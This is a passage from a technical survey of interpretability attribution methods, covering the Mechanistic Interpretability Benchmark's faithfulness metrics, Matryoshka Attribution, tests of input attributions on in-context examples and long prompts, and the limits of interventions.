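Accurate estimates for individual components don't guarantee that the highest-ranked ones reproduce a behaviour together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to test this. A method scores all the edges or nodes of a model, where nodes are attention heads and whole feedforward layers. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked share $k$ as a circuit $\mathcal C_k$ and replaces everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt, one that usually has a different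 answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(\mathcal C_k)=\frac{m(\mathcal C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the two answers, $\mathcal N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a value of 1 means it prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Values above 1 are possible if the replaced components had been working against the correct answer.

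Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model to all of it, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(\mathcal C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer, while CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so a lower CMD is better. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding components that help with a task, and CMD to explaining the whole computation, including unwanted behaviour.

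The table gives CMD for some of the benchmark's combinations of model and task. The IG versions average gradients at five points between the two prompts.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Gemma-2-2B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Edges, IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
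| Edges, activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Edges, learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Nodes, attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Nodes, IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

For edges, a single gradient does almost as well as IG. Across the eleven combinations in the published results, IG has a lower CMD than a single gradient in four, the same CMD in four and a higher one in three. For nodes, IG has a lower CMD in ten of eleven. One likely reason is that swapping a node's whole output is a larger step than swapping what one later component reads from it, so curvature matters more. Node circuits score worse overall because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges, which rules out small circuits.

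Activation patching measures each edge's effect exactly but doesn't always find the best circuit. It comes out slightly ahead on GPT-2 but does much worse than attribution patching on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it takes more compute, and that it measures each edge alone, while building a circuit removes thousands at once. Redundant edges can therefore all score zero and be left out. Zhang and colleagues also warn that low error on individual effects doesn't imply a faithful circuit.

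Published results are hard to compare because researchers disagree about which summary metric to use. Edin and colleagues object to CMD because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components includes them in small circuits, which lowers faithfulness and so raises CMD. They therefore emphasise CPR, the metric on which GIM clearly beat IG and attribution patching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead uses CMD when it replaces IG with relevance patching on Llama 3.1.

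### Matryoshka Attribution

Learned rankings have since overtaken all these gradient methods on CPR. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, leads the benchmark's official leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. Its lead ranges from 46 to 343 percent, depending on the model and task. In separate tests on both nodes and edges, it significantly outperformed gradient times input, IG, GIM, activation patching and two older mask-learning methods.

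The method gives each component $i$ a score $S_i$, initially zero. At every training step it draws a random circuit size $k$ and turns the scores into mask values between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(S_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. Each component then outputs $\alpha_i$ times the value it computes plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its value on the counterfactual prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ changes during training, one ranking has to work for circuits of every size, and each circuit is contained in the larger ones.

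The first training step shows how this relates to ordinary gradient attribution. All scores are still zero, so with $n$ components every mask equals $\alpha=k/n$. Differentiating the loss $\ell$ with respect to a score gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial S_i}=\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(g_i-\bar g),\qquad g_i=\big(h_i-h_i^{\text{cf}}\big)^\top\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial h_i^{\text{mix}}}$$

where $h_i$ is the value the component computes in the partly replaced model, $h_i^{\text{cf}}$ is its counterfactual value, $h_i^{\text{mix}}$ is the mixture it outputs, and $\bar g$ is the average of all the $g_i$. Each $g_i$ is a gradient multiplied by a difference in activations, as in attribution patching, but at a point between the two prompts. Averaging over random values of $k$ moves this point along the path between them, which gives a weighted form of IG. Subtracting $\bar g$ doesn't affect the ranking.

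Later steps go beyond IG because the masks now differ between components. The method computes gradients while highly ranked components are mostly present and the others are mostly replaced, which is close to what the benchmark tests. Like IG, it can detect redundancy because it computes gradients while components are only partly present.

Arora and colleagues identify two weaknesses in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. The area also uses a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits smaller than 10 percent of the model cover only a tenth of the axis. A random ranking gets about 0.25 simply because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

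Circuits with a CPR of 5.6 don't behave like the full model, because their faithfulness averages 5.6 over the range of sizes, and matching the model would give 1. The area between their faithfulness curve and 1 is therefore at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The winning circuits leave out components that oppose the correct answer, which is useful for finding what supports the answer but doesn't test how accurately a method estimates effects.

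Arora and colleagues propose compactness as an alternative. It is the share of cases in which a circuit ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. It can't exceed 1, and small circuits count for much more than large ones. They report that their method also does well on this measure.

### In-context examples

Researchers can test attributions to input tokens with prompts where they know which part determines the answer. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, gave models a series of examples that fit two rules, plus one key example that fits only the correct rule. For instance, turning "a a" into "a a a a" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters, but turning "t t t" into five letters fits only adding two. A good attribution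 method should give the key example the highest score, or at least one of the two highest, since the model needs to compare it with another example.

The in-context experiments used six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned to solve the tasks. The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model to name the most informative example worked better on larger models, especially on two of the six tasks. Janiak and colleagues found sharper transitions between flat regions in larger models, which might make the gradient at the prompt less informative, but the in-context experiments didn't test that explanation.

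The length of the gradient usually did better than gradient times input, and IG was the weakest gradient method on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that the points on IG's path, between zero embeddings and the full prompt, no longer represent the same task. But the comparison is confounded because the other methods explained the difference in probability between the correct answer and the one the wrong rule gives, while IG explained only the probability of the correct answer. IG could therefore credit parts of the prompt that make both answers likely, such as the format.

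Deleting whole examples worked best overall but was far from perfect. The table shows how Gemma-2-2B answered with ten examples when the key example was missing, and how often deletion gave the key example the highest score.

| Choice between rules | Correct when rule A applies | Correct when rule B applies | Deletion ranks key example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
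| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb or object | 100% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Tense or article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's default rules. If the model assumes rule A by default, deleting the key example changes nothing when rule A is correct. This fits the three tasks with a strong default, but it doesn't explain why deletion succeeds in 92 percent of cases on the add-or-multiply task and only 51 percent on the adjective task, since neither has a strong default. The scores depend on how far the probability drops as well as on whether the answer changes, so the model may have been more confident without the key example on the adjective task.

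These failures also raise the question of which attribution is correct. A reader who has no preference between the rules needs the key example. If a model would have given the same answer anyway, a low score may accurately describe how it reached that answer.

### Long prompts

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attribution methods on prompts that hide one relevant passage in a long irrelevant text. All seven gave substantial importance to the irrelevant text, and the error grew with prompt length.

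Small errors per token can add up in a long prompt. Suppose the relevant passage has 20 tokens with a score of 1 each, and each of 10,000 irrelevant tokens has a score of 0.01. The irrelevant text then totals 100, five times as much as the relevant passage, even though every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one. Scores based on the length of the gradient are especially prone to this because they are never negative, so they can't cancel.

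This may be why the in-context experiments gave a more favourable result. When the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, the gradient methods' accuracy on Gemma-2-2B held steady or improved. Those tests compared the scores of short, similar examples, so the total score of the irrelevant ones didn't matter.

The saliency study proposes improving accuracy on long prompts with a method that adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives and optimises these biases for the target token. It reports accuracy 10 to 30 percent higher than existing methods on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. Like Matryoshka Attribution, the method learns its scores over many steps instead of computing them from one gradient.

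### What interventions can establish

An intervention gives the exact effect of a particular change, but that effect can understate importance because of redundancy, or overstate it because the change creates an unnatural combination of states. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the hidden states of only the adjective and the verb in a movie review with those from a review of the opposite sentiment. At two layers, this changed the answer 120 and 122 percent as much as switching the entire review did. The patched states were all real, but the model doesn't normally receive them together with the rest of the original review.

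Tests also favour methods that use the same intervention as the test. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, edge attribution patching on GPT-2 had a CMD of 0.03 when it calculated scores for counterfactual replacements and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual replacements. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias toward deletion in their experiments, since removing the key example makes the correct rule impossible to infer. If a deletion method beats a gradient on such a test, it is better at predicting the effect of deletion, which may not be the effect the user wants to know.

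Comparing the scores with circuits worked out by hand avoids this bias, but Syed and colleagues note that those circuits are imperfect and exist only for tasks researchers already understand. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit for the names task. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest. Edge attribution patching scored 0.73 and the best version of IG scored 0.81. Activation patching, which measures the single-edge effects that the gradients are meant to approximate, scored only 0.28.
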